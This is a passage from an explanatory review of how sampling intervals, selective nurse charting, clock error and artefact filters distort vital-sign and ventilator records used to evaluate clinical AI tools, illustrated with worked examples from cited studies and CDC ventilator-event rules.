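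Even with better timing and perfect copying, about two thirds of the episodes would still be missing, so at four or five entries per visit, sparse sampling accounts for most of the loss. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the simulated nurse also copies false readings from a loose probe that a real nurse would have left out.

### What 15-minute sampling does to event counts

Shah and colleagues tried to directly measure the effect of the sampling interval. They studied 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over some of the work of the heart and lungs. All had an arterial line, and the monitor data included a mean arterial pressure (MAP) reading every five seconds. The team took medians of these readings over longer and longer intervals and compared the results with the EHR, where the median gap between entries was 30 minutes.

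They divided each child's stay into three-minute windows and counted a window as a hypotension event if every reading in it was below the 10th percentile for the child's age. Hypertension events were windows with every reading above the 90th percentile. The last column below is calculated from their published counts, on the assumption that no two charted readings fell in the same window:

| Record | MAP readings | Hypotension events | Hypertension events | Hypotension events as a share of windows with a reading |
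|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 11,432,379 | 13,936 | 1,525 | 4.4% |
| Every minute | 954,014 | 17,634 | 2,293 | 5.5% |
| Every 5 minutes | 190,926 | 12,044 | 1,573 | 6.3% |
| Every 15 minutes | 63,717 | 3,803 | 410 | 6.0% |
| Every 30 minutes | 31,893 | 1,814 | 154 | 5.7% |
| EHR | 29,167 | 3,471 | 1,587 | 11.9% |

Hypotension events fell by 72.7 per cent when Shah and colleagues sampled every 15 minutes instead of every five seconds. This does not show that about three quarters of brief episodes vanish, as they conclude, because the counting method alone would cut the total by about 80 per cent. With one reading every 15 minutes, only one three-minute window in five contains a reading, and an empty window cannot count as an event. An hour of unbroken low pressure therefore produces 20 events in the five-second data and four in the 15-minute data, although both records show that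 the pressure was low for the hour. The actual fall was slightly smaller than 80 per cent because a window with a single reading qualifies more easily than one in which all 36 readings have to be low. Shah and colleagues point out this second effect, which also makes the count rise at first as readings become sparser.

The change from five-minute to 15-minute intervals is easier to interpret, because no window contains more than one reading at either interval. The number of readings fell by 67 per cent and hypotension events fell by 68 per cent, so almost all of the drop in events came from having fewer readings to count.

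Their other measure, burden, is less sensitive to this problem. Burden adds up how far the pressure lay beyond the threshold and for how long, then divides by the length of the recording. The hypotension burden fell by only 9 per cent between five-second and 15-minute sampling, so the loss is much smaller than three quarters of all instability. Sparse readings can still seriously damage an evaluation, because they blur when each episode started and ended, and a tool that predicts episodes needs those times.

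The comparison is also limited for short episodes because the team's cleaning rule for sudden, short-lived changes would have deleted a real four-minute collapse in pressure, even from the five-second data. Most of the brief episodes that remained must have developed gradually.

The published figures also contain an error. The abstract gives 1,573 hypertension events at five-second sampling, but the results table lists that count for five-minute sampling and 1,525 for five-second sampling. The percentage fall to 410 is nearly the same from either count. The EHR contained 1,587 hypertension events, more than the monitor data at either of these sampling intervals.

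### Selective timing

The EHR in this ECMO study had slightly fewer readings than the half-hourly monitor data, but almost twice as many hypotension events and ten times as many hypertension events. If nurses had charted at regular intervals, the event counts should have been similar. The most natural explanation, which Shah and colleagues favour, is that staff charted more often when the pressure was abnormal. This comparison comes closest of any here to isolating the effect of selective timing, because the two sources have nearly the same number of readings.

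The true effect is probably smaller than those ratios suggest. Half-hourly medians hide brief highs and lows that a nurse might record, although the share of low readings in the chart was also about twice that in the five-minute data. Pooling the children gives the most weight to those with the most charted readings, who may also have had the least stable pressures. For the median child, 13.5 per cent of charted values were low, compared with 10.4 per cent of the monitor's. For high pressure, the figures were 4.4 and 2.2 per cent.

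Mean hypertension burden was 0.39 mmHg in the EHR and 0.24 in the five-second data, while hypotension burden was nearly the same in both (0.48 and 0.47). Extra charting during instability does not easily explain the difference in hypertension burden, because burden is weighted by time, so ten readings in an unstable hour count no more than two in an equally unstable hour. A single high value before a long gap can inflate the burden more. Suppose a child's MAP is 100 for five minutes and then returns to 70, the threshold is 80, and the nurse charts the 100 and, an hour later, the 70. The calculation draws a straight line between the two values, which puts the child above the threshold for 40 minutes.

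However, long gaps should exaggerate the hypotension burden too, and it was not exaggerated. Flushing an arterial line pushes readings up, which might explain the difference. The cleaning rule detects jumps between readings five seconds apart, so it could remove a flush from the monitor data but not from charted values half an hour apart. If nurses accepted even a few such readings, the chart would show hypertension that the cleaned monitor data lacked. Shah and colleagues advise readers to treat burdens from sparse charts as lower limits, but their hypertension result does not fit that advice.

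In Philadelphia, by contrast, the chart had less abnormal time than the monitor for every vital sign. Data cleaning may again be part of the reason. Dziorny and colleagues removed only impossible values from the monitor data, so plausible but false readings, such as an SpO2 of 85 from a slipping probe, stayed in. They suggest that such artefacts tend to lower SpO2 and raise heart rate and respiratory rate, which matches the direction of the differences they found. Neither hospital's result can therefore be attributed to nurses' charting alone.

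Selective timing also seems to vary between departments. At Stanford, the same number of entries spaced evenly over the visit would have given better coverage than the nurses' actual entries. Emergency nurses chart when they do for many reasons, such as a patient's arrival or a free minute between tasks, and those moments may not coincide with a change in the patient's condition.

### Smoothing and rounding by people

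Smoothing means staff write down a more normal number than the one they saw. Several older studies of anaesthesia reported it, but most compared sparse handwritten records with dense automatic ones, which will contain more extreme values even if staff copy every number correctly.

Tomlinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings*, largely avoided this problem. They compared paper charts with monitor data from 271 patients on an Oxford ward for people recovering from major abdominal surgery, with between 3,740 and 3,896 pairs of readings for each vital sign. They paired each charted value with the median of the five minutes of monitor data around it, so both numbers described the same moment. They corrected the times on the paper charts by finding the matching blood pressure readings in the monitor's log. These two steps removed most of the effect of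 sparse sampling and clock error.

If staff smooth their readings, the gap between chart and monitor should widen as the readings become more abnormal. Tomlinson and colleagues found no significant trend for heart rate or respiratory rate, and a small one for SpO2. At an SpO2 of about 91 per cent, staff charted values on average 0.9 points higher than the monitor's, which is within the error of most pulse oximeters.

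An earlier study by Taenzer and colleagues found that charted and recorded SpO2 differed by 6.5 points when the monitor read below 90 per cent. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that the study's method produced much of this difference. Taenzer's team selected moments when the monitor reading was low. Some of those readings were low only by chance or because of a poor signal, so a second reading of the same patient would tend to be higher, whoever took it. Tomlinson and colleagues avoided this problem by relating the gap to the average of the two readings. When they repeated the calculation the older way, they found false correlations in their own data.

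Individual charted values could be far from the monitor's, even though there was no consistent bias. For heart rate, about 95 per cent of monitor readings were between 17 beats a minute below the charted value and 15 above it. For respiratory rate, the range was from 8 breaths a minute below to 6 above. Differences of this size would often change a patient's early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. Rounding presumably contributes to the scatter, but Tomlinson and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. Some disagreement about respiratory rate was inevitable, because nurses on this ward were supposed to count breaths by watching the chest, while the monitor estimated them from electrical changes across it.

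The researchers also checked whether a nurse's arrival disturbs the patient, by comparing monitor readings from before and during the observation. The average SpO2 differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is evidence against the idea that nurses miss long low-oxygen episodes on ordinary wards because their arrival wakes the patient, although a patient in deep sleep might react more than the average patient in this sample.

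The Oxford result comes from one ward between 2009 and 2013. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether smoothing occurs in operating theatres, where staff may fill in the record from memory after a crisis.

Nurses can also produce a smooth record without altering any number if they chart a typical reading. In *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations*, Muñoz-Bonet, Posadas-Blázquez and colleagues (2023) compared nurses' hourly entries with monitor data for 32 children with severe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The nurses did not know the study's purpose and could not see the hourly statistics.

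The heart rates that nurses charted averaged 107, the same as the monitor's hourly medians. The monitor's hourly maximums averaged 122 and its minimums 97. SpO2 followed the same pattern. The nurses' entries and the hourly medians both averaged 98.8 per cent, while the hourly minimums averaged 96.2 per cent. Agreement was much weaker for respiratory rate, particularly once the children had improved and were moving about more.

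Muñoz-Bonet and colleagues conclude that automatic averages could replace the manual entries and save nurses time. That seems reasonable for describing how a child is doing overall. But if averages can replace these charted values, the charted values lose short episodes just as hourly medians do, however carefully the nurse records them.

### Clock error

Two records can contain identical readings and still appear to disagree if their clocks differ. The invented patient's MAP was 57 mmHg at 04:00 and 74 at 04:03. If a nurse copies the 57 correctly but the chart's clock is three minutes fast, a researcher who matches the records by time will compare the 57 with the 74 and find an error of 17 mmHg.

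Hospital clocks can be wrong by much more than this. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, described a survey of about 1,700 devices at four American hospitals in which 3 per cent showed the correct time and 20 per cent were off by at least half an hour. The survey is more than a decade old, and hospitals that synchronise their devices over a network should do far better.

*Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) reviews how timing errors arise. Clocks drift apart at a steady rate unless something corrects them. In one case, a video camera and the server for a hospital's medical records diverged by about half a second an hour, which would add up to six minutes in a month. Monitors also add a short delay. One common model, for example, calculates heart rate from the last twelve beats. People add larger errors. In an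 emergency, some staff take the time from a wall clock and others from their own watches, and many later round it to the nearest five or fifteen minutes.

Dziorny and colleagues assumed that the clocks in Philadelphia agreed, but their data suggest that some recorded times were wrong. Nurses typically entered a reading in the EHR six to nine minutes after its recorded time, but they entered between 7.7 and 15.1 per cent of readings, depending on the vital sign, before that time. This could happen if a nurse measured and entered a blood pressure at 02:57 but recorded its time as 03:00.

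Clock error has little effect on average values or on the share of time a patient spends below a threshold, because moving a whole record by five minutes leaves its readings unchanged. It has a large effect on matched pairs when a vital sign is changing quickly, which is also when a patient is most likely to be in trouble. Tomlinson and colleagues corrected the clocks but did not report how much difference this made, so their results do not show how much of the scatter in other studies comes from mismatched times. Calculating the agreement with both the original and the corrected times would provide that figure.

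## How can artefact filtering change the result of a study?

An artefact filter is a rule or model that removes or replaces readings judged to be false. In one group of surgical patients, changing the filter lowered the share with very low blood pressure from 55 to 24 per cent, but had much less effect on the link between low pressure and heart injury. Different filters may also have contributed to the conflicting results from Philadelphia and the ECMO study.

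### Why researchers filter their data

An anaesthetist who sees a flat ECG beside a normal blood pressure wave knows that an electrode has probably come off, but a researcher who opens the same record later may see only a heart rate of zero.

Artefacts are rare overall but often much more common among abnormal values, which studies count. Kool, van Waes and colleagues measured this in Utrecht for *Artifacts in research data obtained from an anesthesia information and management system* (2012). Kool attended all 86 operations, watched the values as the software stored them, and checked doubtful ones with the anaesthesia staff.

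| Vital sign | Artefacts among all stored values | Artefacts among abnormal values |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| SpO2 | 0.3% | 24% |
| Blood pressure, cuff | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood pressure, arterial line | 14% | 27% |
| ST segment (a part of the heart trace that can show strain) | 4.7% | 83% |

These artefacts remained even though the software stored only the median of each minute. The arterial-line figures come from 12 patients, and most of the false readings occurred before the first incision or after the surgeon had closed the wound. Between incision and closure, only 3.9 per cent of arterial-line values were false.

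A short filter can remove brief artefacts but not long ones. Just over half of the false arterial-line values arose because someone had moved the sensor or the patient, and another fifth because nobody had zeroed the sensor. Only one came from a flush. Flushes are brief, so the one-minute median presumably removed nearly all of them. The remaining artefacts lasted about 14 minutes on average, which is longer than many real episodes of low pressure.

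### The main types of filter

In *Artifact Processing Methods Influence on Intraoperative Hypotension Quantification and Outcome Effect Estimates*, Pasma, Peelen and colleagues (2020) searched the literature and found 38 papers with filters suitable for minute-by-minute surgical data. They tested three types of filter. Learned filters are a fourth type.

A limits filter rejects any reading outside a fixed range. Pasma and colleagues tested two versions. The stricter one keeps a reading only if the MAP is between 40 and 160 mmHg and the pulse pressure (systolic minus diastolic) is between 20 and 150 mmHg. The looser one lowers the minimum MAP to 20 mmHg and the minimum pulse pressure to 10 mmHg.

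The limit for one measurement can also depend on the value of another. The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group (MPOG), a network of hospitals that pools anaesthesia records, rejects a pulse pressure below 10 when the systolic pressure is under 100, and below 30 when it is over 150. According to MPOG (2018), doctors agreed on what counts as an artefact, and reviewers set the limits by checking thousands of cases by hand. The cases came from adults with pulsatile blood flow. A heart-lung machine can produce a steady flow with almost no pulse, and the filter would then reject correct readings.

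**Moving median.** This filter replaces every reading with the median of the *n* readings centred on it, where *n* is odd:

*y*ᵢ = median(*x*ᵢ₋ₕ, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ᵢ₊ₕ), with *h* = (*n* − 1)/2

Pasma and colleagues used windows of five and seven readings.

**Distance from the local median.** This filter splits the record into blocks of ten readings and finds each block's median and interquartile range (IQR), the width of its middle half. It rejects a reading *x* if

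|*x* − median| > the larger of *k* × IQR and 10 mmHg

Pasma and colleagues set *k* to 1, 2 and 3. The filter rejects sudden changes more readily than gradual ones. If eight readings in a block are near 71 and two are 48, the IQR is tiny and all three settings reject both low readings, whether or not they are real. In a slower fall, the low readings widen the IQR, which makes the filter less likely to reject them.

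**Learned filters** use a model to estimate how likely a reading or pulse is to be false, and reject it if that likelihood exceeds a chosen cut-off. Some models learn from examples that people have labelled. Others learn to reconstruct ordinary pulses and reject any pulse they reconstruct badly.

Once a filter has rejected a reading, the researcher has to decide what fills the gap. Suppose MAP is recorded every minute, and two rejected readings fall between a 72 and a 60. Carrying the last good value forward replaces them with 72 and 72. Drawing a straight line between the good values gives 68 and 64, which adds a minute below 65. Pasma and colleagues filled gaps with straight lines.

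Filters for clinical importance differ from artefact filters because they can suppress accurate readings. One of the systems compared in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* removes artefacts, then holds back an alert for an SpO2 of 88 per cent until it has lasted ten minutes. A researcher who applied this second step as "data cleaning" would delete real episodes.

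### How a moving median can erase an episode

Suppose a monitor records these MAP readings a minute apart:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 72 | 70 | 58 | 48 | 47 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 71 |
| Five-reading median | | | 58 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 60 | | |
| Seven-reading median | | | | 58 | 58 | 58 | | | |

(The blank cells need readings from outside the table.)

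The pressure was below 50 for three readings. The five-reading median keeps all three below 50, although it raises the lowest from 47 to 49. The seven-reading median replaces all three with 58, which removes the episode.

The median of *n* readings is the middle one in order of size, so it is below a threshold only if at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the readings are. A median filter therefore erases any isolated run of low readings shorter than that. A run of at least (*n* + 1)/2 readings keeps its full length, because even a window centred on its first or last reading contains enough low readings. The shortest run the filter keeps is three readings for a window of five and four for a window of seven.

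The condition that a dip be isolated matters because two short dips close together can jointly take up enough of the filter's window to affect its output. The filter may then also turn the normal readings between the dips into low ones.

The filter's effect also depends on the threshold. In the same series, five readings are below 65, so the seven-reading median still shows a five-minute episode, assuming normal readings on either side. But the lowest value rises from 47 to 58, and the total depth below 65, summed minute by minute, falls by about half, from 63 to 33.

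The rule also applies to artefacts, so a false reading that lasts long enough will survive filtering. Cuff pressures are a particular problem because some monitors keep sending the last reading until the next inflation. Jia (2026), in *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG*, examined about 1.29 million two-second blood pressure records from 455 operations and found that almost 99 per cent were repeats. The records contained only 14,019 inflations, or one for every 92 records. If someone leans on the cuff, such a monitor repeats the false reading dozens of times, and neither a short moving median nor the IQR filter would reject it.

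### Eight approaches on the same 2,988 operations

Pasma and colleagues applied seven filters, and no filter, to the records of 2,988 operations in Utrecht between 2011 and 2014. The patients were at least 60 years old, had an arterial line, and underwent non-cardiac surgery of intermediate or high risk. The last two columns give medians across patients:

| Filter | Any MAP below 50 | Any MAP below 65 | Greatest depth below 65 (mmHg) | Minutes below 65 |
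|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 90% | 17 | 22 |
| Limits, looser | 46% | 89% | 14 | 21 |
| Limits, stricter | 40% | 88% | 13 | 20 |
| IQR, *k* = 3 | 47% | 88% | 15 | 22 |
| IQR, *k* = 2 | 43% | 87% | 14 | 21 |
| IQR, *k* = 1 | 35% | 85% | 12 | 21 |
| Median of five | 29% | 80% | 10 | 19 |
| Median of seven | 24% | 76% | 8 | 18 |

The number of patients with a MAP below 50 fell from 1,654 without a filter to 705 with the seven-reading median filter. Someone using these records as labels for an AI tool would lose more than half of the positive cases through filtering alone.

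The count of patients below 50 mmHg is so sensitive to filtering because a single reading is enough to include a patient, and many patients only just qualified. Without a filter, the median patient's lowest pressure was 2 mmHg below 50. By contrast, the median time below 65 mmHg was 22 minutes, and a seven-minute window cannot erase an unbroken episode of that length.

Pasma and colleagues also tested whether hypotension was associated with heart injury, which they defined as a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Within three days, 27 per cent of the patients had such an injury. For a MAP below 50, the odds ratio (where 1 means no association) was 1.16 without a filter. The highest odds ratio with a filter was 1.24, under the stricter limits.

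Filtering can greatly reduce the number of patients with low readings but barely change the association between low readings and heart injury, because the association depends on a comparison between patients with and without the injury. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with heart injury have a reading below 50, compared with 53 of every 100 without. The odds ratio is 1.33. If a filter reduces these numbers to 30 and 24, about half as many patients have a low reading, but the odds ratio is 1.36. The association would change much more if false readings were concentrated in one group, for instance because sicker patients have more blood samples taken from their lines.

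Pasma and colleagues standardised their odds ratios, which makes the results look slightly more stable across filters than they were. Each odds ratio describes a difference of one standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no measure like this one is only about half the difference between no and yes. In a direct comparison of patients with and without hypotension, 1.16 and 1.24 become roughly 1.35 and 1.55. The choice of threshold and of hypotension measure still affected the odds ratios more than the choice of filter did.

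The results don't support choosing the filter with the strongest association, even though removing errors should make a real link clearer. The stricter limits gave the highest odds ratio for a MAP below 50 but the lowest, 1.14, for a MAP below 65. Pasma and colleagues had no independent record of which readings were false, so their study shows how much the filters' results differ but not which filter is right.

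Even the "unfiltered" data had passed through two filters. The monitor smoothed the pressure signal, and the hospital's software then stored the median of 12 readings for each minute. The effect of using no filter could therefore be larger than the table shows. *INSPIRE, a publicly available research dataset for perioperative medicine* also provides vital signs as medians, at intervals of five minutes or more, so a researcher who adds no filter is still working with filtered data.

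### People as filters

Clinicians filter data too, and they often have better information than a program does. They can see the surgeon leaning on the cuff.

Wax, Beilin and colleagues (2008), in *Manual editing of automatically recorded data in an anesthesia information management system*, examined 29,491 anaesthetics at one academic hospital in 2006. In 19 per cent of cases, someone had marked at least one automatic reading as invalid, most commonly a pulse rate, blood pressure or SpO2, usually without entering a replacement value. Among the 58 senior anaesthetists, the median editing rate was 7 per cent of the cases they handled alone. Editing was more likely when a trainee or nurse anaesthetist took part, in emergencies, and in patients with an arterial line.

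Clinicians were also more likely to invalidate extreme values, and their edits usually made the remaining readings less variable. This pattern could arise if clinicians removed only artefacts, since a loose probe or a flushed line often gives an extreme number, or if they deleted true readings because they looked bad. Nobody can tell which happened without the deleted readings.

### Do people agree on what an artefact is?

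Researchers usually judge a filter by comparing it with human annotations, so the result is only as reliable as those annotations. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (2020), Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues had two medical students watch 88 operations and note every disturbance of the arterial pressure signal. A researcher who could see the full health record but not the students' notes later marked the false readings from the same operations.

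The two methods marked similar numbers of readings, but mostly different ones. Of the 5,711 one-minute readings, the students' notes covered more than half of the minute for 118 (2.1 per cent), and the researcher marked 124 (2.2 per cent). Only 38 readings were on both lists. The researcher missed two thirds of the disturbances that the students saw, and most of the readings the researcher marked were not on the students' list.

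Overall agreement was 97 per cent, but chance alone would give 96 per cent because nearly all readings were normal. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is about 0.30 when calculated from the published counts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an artefact. If a nurse draws blood for 35 seconds, the signal is clearly disturbed, but the number stored for that minute may still look plausible. The students would then record an artefact where the researcher would see nothing wrong. Counting every minute with any disturbance, however brief, raises the students' artefact rate from 2.1 to 6.1 per cent.

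Adding annotators does not necessarily resolve whether an alert is real or an artefact. In *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015) used a committee of four experts to label 631 alerts from a ward for patients who need close monitoring. The committee could also label an alert "unable to classify", which seems sensible because forcing a decision would make doubtful cases look certain.

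### How well do the filters work?

Maleczek, Laxar and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Five Algorithmic Methods and Machine Learning Pattern Recognition*, tested simple filters and a neural network on 392,808 readings from 106 patients in Vienna. At least two experts screened every record and marked 1.3 per cent of the readings as artefacts. No method was best in every case. The neural network found about 60 per cent of the false systolic pressures from arterial lines, more than the simple filters did, but only a third of the false heart rates in intensive care.

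Every method kept more than 90 per cent of good readings, but good readings are so numerous that even a small error rate can remove many of them. Suppose 1.3 per cent of 100,000 readings are false, and a filter removes 60 per cent of those while keeping 95 per cent of the good ones. It removes 780 artefacts and 4,935 good readings. If the good readings it removes are mostly unusual ones, the filter will delete many of the episodes researchers are looking for.

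Tests of recent learned filters often do not cover this problem. *Generalised Label-free Artefact Cleaning for Real-time Medical Pulsatile Time Series* (Chen, Olakorede and colleagues, 2025) describes GenClean, a model trained without labels on 500 hours of arterial pressure recordings from 150 patients with brain injuries in Cambridge. On five intensive care patients from an American database, GenClean was 95.6 per cent accurate, finding 94.3 per cent of artefacts and keeping 97.2 per cent of good samples.

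Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the test samples were artefacts. If the true share were 2 per cent, the same error rates would mean that around six in ten rejected samples were good. Cleaning also reduced the number of pulses with high blood pressure from 2,134 to 1,661. Chen and colleagues present this 22 per cent drop as evidence that the method is useful in practice, but it doesn't by itself show that the removed pulses were false.

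*Evaluating artifact detection algorithms for the arterial blood pressure waveform* (Okeke, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared six families of model on data from patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest. Experts graded 10,005 pulses, and the final test used 1,493 pulses from ten patients. The most accurate single model detected 80 per cent of artefacts and kept 94 per cent of good pulses. A combination of models detected 95 per cent of artefacts but kept only 73 per cent of good pulses. The combination might suit a study of average pressure but would be a poor choice for counting brief episodes.

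Okeke and colleagues also tested whether filtering improves another model's forecasts. Filtering cut the average error by 21 per cent, and an error measure that gives extra weight to large misses by 59 per cent, so most of the benefit probably came from removing a few extreme values. Such a comparison is fair only if both versions predict the same future readings, because the task becomes easier if the filter also removes difficult values from the readings to be predicted.

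Filters that do well in one study often do less well on new patients or devices. Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* (2025) and could not identify a leading method, partly because the studies were small and few teams tested their filters on outside data. One filter had a reported success rate of 99.4 per cent in 20 people, but when another team tried it on women having caesarean deliveries, it did worse than their own filter, whose results were fairly modest.

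Filters can even create artefacts. Jia studied monitors that record brain waves during anaesthesia and send a test current through the electrodes about every ten minutes. Applying a standard frequency filter before removing the test current can produce several seconds of flat signal, which looks like dangerously deep anaesthesia. Removing the test current first eliminated about 98 per cent of the false flat stretches and kept 99 per cent of the genuine ones. A paper that lists its filters without their order may therefore leave out something important.

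### Filters that change without notice

A filter can change between two evaluations without the evaluator knowing. A software update may alter the limits, a new default may widen the median window, or a cleaning program may overwrite the original readings.

Suppose that in June a hospital starts using an AI tool to prevent low blood pressure, and an update that month widens the median window from five readings to seven. Three-minute drops below 50 then disappear from the record, so hypotension seems to become rarer even if the tool has no effect.

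Artefact filtering can change the result of a quality measure in the same way. Under one MPOG measure, a case succeeds if the MAP is below 65 for no more than 15 minutes in total, with artefacts identified by a shared set of rules. For example, a patient might have 14 minutes of artefact-free readings below 65 and three separate low readings of 64 over 56. The pulse pressure of those three readings is 8, which is below MPOG's minimum of 10, so the filter rejects them and the case succeeds. If MPOG lowered the minimum to 5, the three readings would count, the total would be 17 minutes, and the case would fail.

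The best protection is to flag suspect readings instead of deleting them. MPOG's blood pressure dataset keeps every original value and stores the cleaned values in a separate column. Each rejected value has a code for the rule that rejected it. One code marks readings that a clinician rejected by hand, so a researcher can separate human decisions from automatic ones and reverse either.

A moving median replaces every reading without singling any out, so flags alone are not enough and the hospital has to store both the raw and the filtered series. It also needs to record the filter's version number and settings with the cleaned data, and to keep the old version working so that it can process new and old readings in the same way. A dated list of changes helps too. For example, the list for a blood pressure measure by Shah, Kheterpal and colleagues (2015) shows that the exclusion rules changed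 in June and July 2022, so anyone comparing scores from before and after that summer knows to check whether the changes affected them.

Keeping artefacts can also show what staff were doing. When a nurse draws blood from an arterial line, pressure builds up against a closed tap and leaves a shape like a shark's fin in the waveform. Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Needles in Needle Stacks*, trained a model to detect this shape using about 1,800 labelled examples, and ran it live at a Toronto children's hospital to count how often staff accessed the lines. For an evaluator, the same shape at 02:14 would be good evidence that a sudden change in pressure came from blood sampling rather than a change in the patient's condition.

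## Do ventilators, infusion pumps and glucose sensors raise the same problem?

All three devices raise it, but in different ways. Staff usually chart ventilator settings correctly, but the standard American method of using those settings to count complications can give different counts depending on how often staff chart them. Drug infusion records often don't match the pump at the bedside. Glucose sensors add a further difficulty because an evaluator may judge an automated insulin system by the same readings the system uses to choose its doses.

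### Ventilator settings and ventilator measurements

A ventilator setting stays the same until staff change it. The two settings that matter most here are FiO2 and PEEP. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, from 0.21 (ordinary air) to 1.0. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath, usually between 0 and 15 centimetres of water (cmH2O).

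A few chart entries a day can describe a device setting completely, provided staff enter every change. But a chart can only sample measurements such as the patient's breathing rate, which vary from breath to breath.

Exports can mix up settings and measurements, because ventilators also measure the oxygen and pressure they deliver. *An automated retrospective VAE-surveillance tool for future quality improvement studies* (Wolffers, Faltys and colleagues, 2021) used automatic recordings from an intensive care unit in Bern and found that measured values tended to fluctuate around the setting. A ventilator set to 60 per cent oxygen might report 58. An evaluator who counts every change in a column that mixes the two would mistake many of these fluctuations for changes to the setting.

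Some hospitals send ventilator data to the flowsheet automatically, while in others staff type in some or all of it. An Australian hospital guide, *ICU Documentation iView ICU Ventilation* (2023), tells staff to enter the type and mode of ventilation by hand. The flowsheet opens in hourly columns, and staff are supposed to switch to the actual time when they change a setting. If a nurse raises the FiO2 at 10:10 and forgets to switch, the change may appear at 10:00, before it happened, or at 11:00.

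The most detailed comparison of manual and automatic ventilator charting comes from LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. In *Assessing Data Quality in Manual Entry of Ventilator Settings* (2007), Vawdrey, Gardner and colleagues analysed 29,054 charting events from 678 patients. *Automated data collection from mechanical ventilators in the intensive care unit* (2007), a dissertation on a cohort of the same size at the same hospital, compares respiratory therapists' entries, made about every two hours, with ventilator data collected every five seconds. It concludes that automatic collection removes delays and reduces entry errors, even in a hospital where staff already chart settings well.

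For measured values, the dissertation reports the same pattern that other studies found for vital signs. The chart and the ventilator differed little on average, but individual differences were large enough to matter clinically, and clinicians often missed episodes of fast breathing.

Those gaps could affect treatment, because a computer protocol used the therapists' entries to produce instructions for adjusting the ventilator for 469 of the patients. If a therapist charts a calm breathing rate and the patient starts to tire ten minutes later, the protocol may advise less support. An evaluator who replays the protocol on the charted data will find that advice sensible, because only the ventilator's own data would show that the patient was tiring.

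One wrong setting can also change how ill a patient appears. Clinicians often judge the lungs by dividing the oxygen pressure in arterial blood by the FiO2, and a result below 300 mmHg suggests lung injury. With an oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg and an FiO2 of 0.60, the ratio is 133. If someone leaves the FiO2 at 0.21 when entering the blood test, the ratio becomes 381 and the lungs look healthy. *Prone Positioning in Mechanically Ventilated COVID-19 Patients* reports this error in its data and corrects it with values downloaded from the ventilators.

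### The American definition of a ventilator-associated event

Hospitals once counted pneumonia cases in ventilated patients using definitions that relied partly on chest X-rays, and doctors often disagreed on how to read them. In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a definition for adults that begins with ventilator settings. The current version is in CDC's *Ventilator-Associated Event (VAE)* (2026).

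The definition reduces each calendar day to two numbers, the daily minimum PEEP and the daily minimum FiO2. Each is the lowest setting that staff maintained for more than one hour. If *m*(*d*) is the minimum PEEP on day *d*, an event begins on day *d* when

*m*(*d* − 1) ≤ *m*(*d* − 2), and both *m*(*d*) and *m*(*d* + 1) are at least *m*(*d* − 2) + 3 cmH2O

To meet the definition, a patient must have two days of stable or falling PEEP, followed by two days with PEEP at least 3 cmH2O higher. The same rule applies to FiO2, with a rise of at least 0.20. The definition treats all PEEP values from 0 to 5 cmH2O as equal, so a patient who starts at 5 or below has to reach 8. Signs of infection move an event into a higher tier, but every tier requires this sustained rise in PEEP or FiO2.

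The CDC protocol is for counting events across a hospital, and the agency warns against using it to manage individual patients. It is attractive because software can do nearly all of the counting. *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* points out that almost every element of the protocol is already a structured field in the EHR.

CDC's *2026 NHSN Pediatric Ventilator Associated Events PedVAE Checklist* (2026) sets out a version for children that uses mean airway pressure, abbreviated MAP, instead of PEEP. A program that searches a children's database for "MAP" could therefore return mean airway pressure alongside mean arterial pressure.

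### One patient at five charting intervals

The rule uses recorded values, so the test for "more than one hour" depends on how often a hospital's staff or devices record them. A setting needs five consecutive entries to qualify with 15-minute charting, three with 30-minute charting and two with hourly charting. If a unit charts less often than hourly, the lowest recorded value counts, however briefly the patient was at that setting.

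A second hypothetical patient has a PEEP of 5 on his third and fourth days on the ventilator and 8 on the fifth. On the sixth day it is 8 except between 10:10 and 11:40, when staff try 5 but return to 8 because his oxygen falls. On the seventh day he improves, and they lower it to 5 for good. His FiO2 never changes.

| Record of the sixth day | Entries at PEEP 5 | Daily minimum | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|
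| Every minute | 90 in a row | 5 | No |
| Every 15 minutes | 6 in a row | 5 | No |
| Every 30 minutes | 3 in a row | 5 | No |
| Every hour | 1, at 11:00 | 8 | Yes |
| Every four hours | None | 8 | Yes |

All five records are accurate, and the rule is applied correctly in each. The hourly result depends on when the trial happens to start, since a 90-minute trial covers two hourly entries half of the time. If staff had started at 10:40, the chart would have shown 5 at both 11:00 and 12:00, and the event would have disappeared.

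Four-hourly charting can also miss an event that the minute-level data confirm. If PEEP were 5 for just ten minutes around noon and a therapist charted it then, 5 would become the daily minimum and the event would not be counted.

The minute-level answer follows the wording of the definition most closely, but it doesn't obviously describe the patient better. He did need more support for two days, and the failed trial at 10:10 is good evidence of that. A denser record makes it possible to apply the definition more exactly, but it doesn't make the definition a better test of illness.

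### When software counts the events

Brief artefacts especially distort a measure built on daily minimums, because one false low reading on a day of worsening can pull the minimum down and hide the event.

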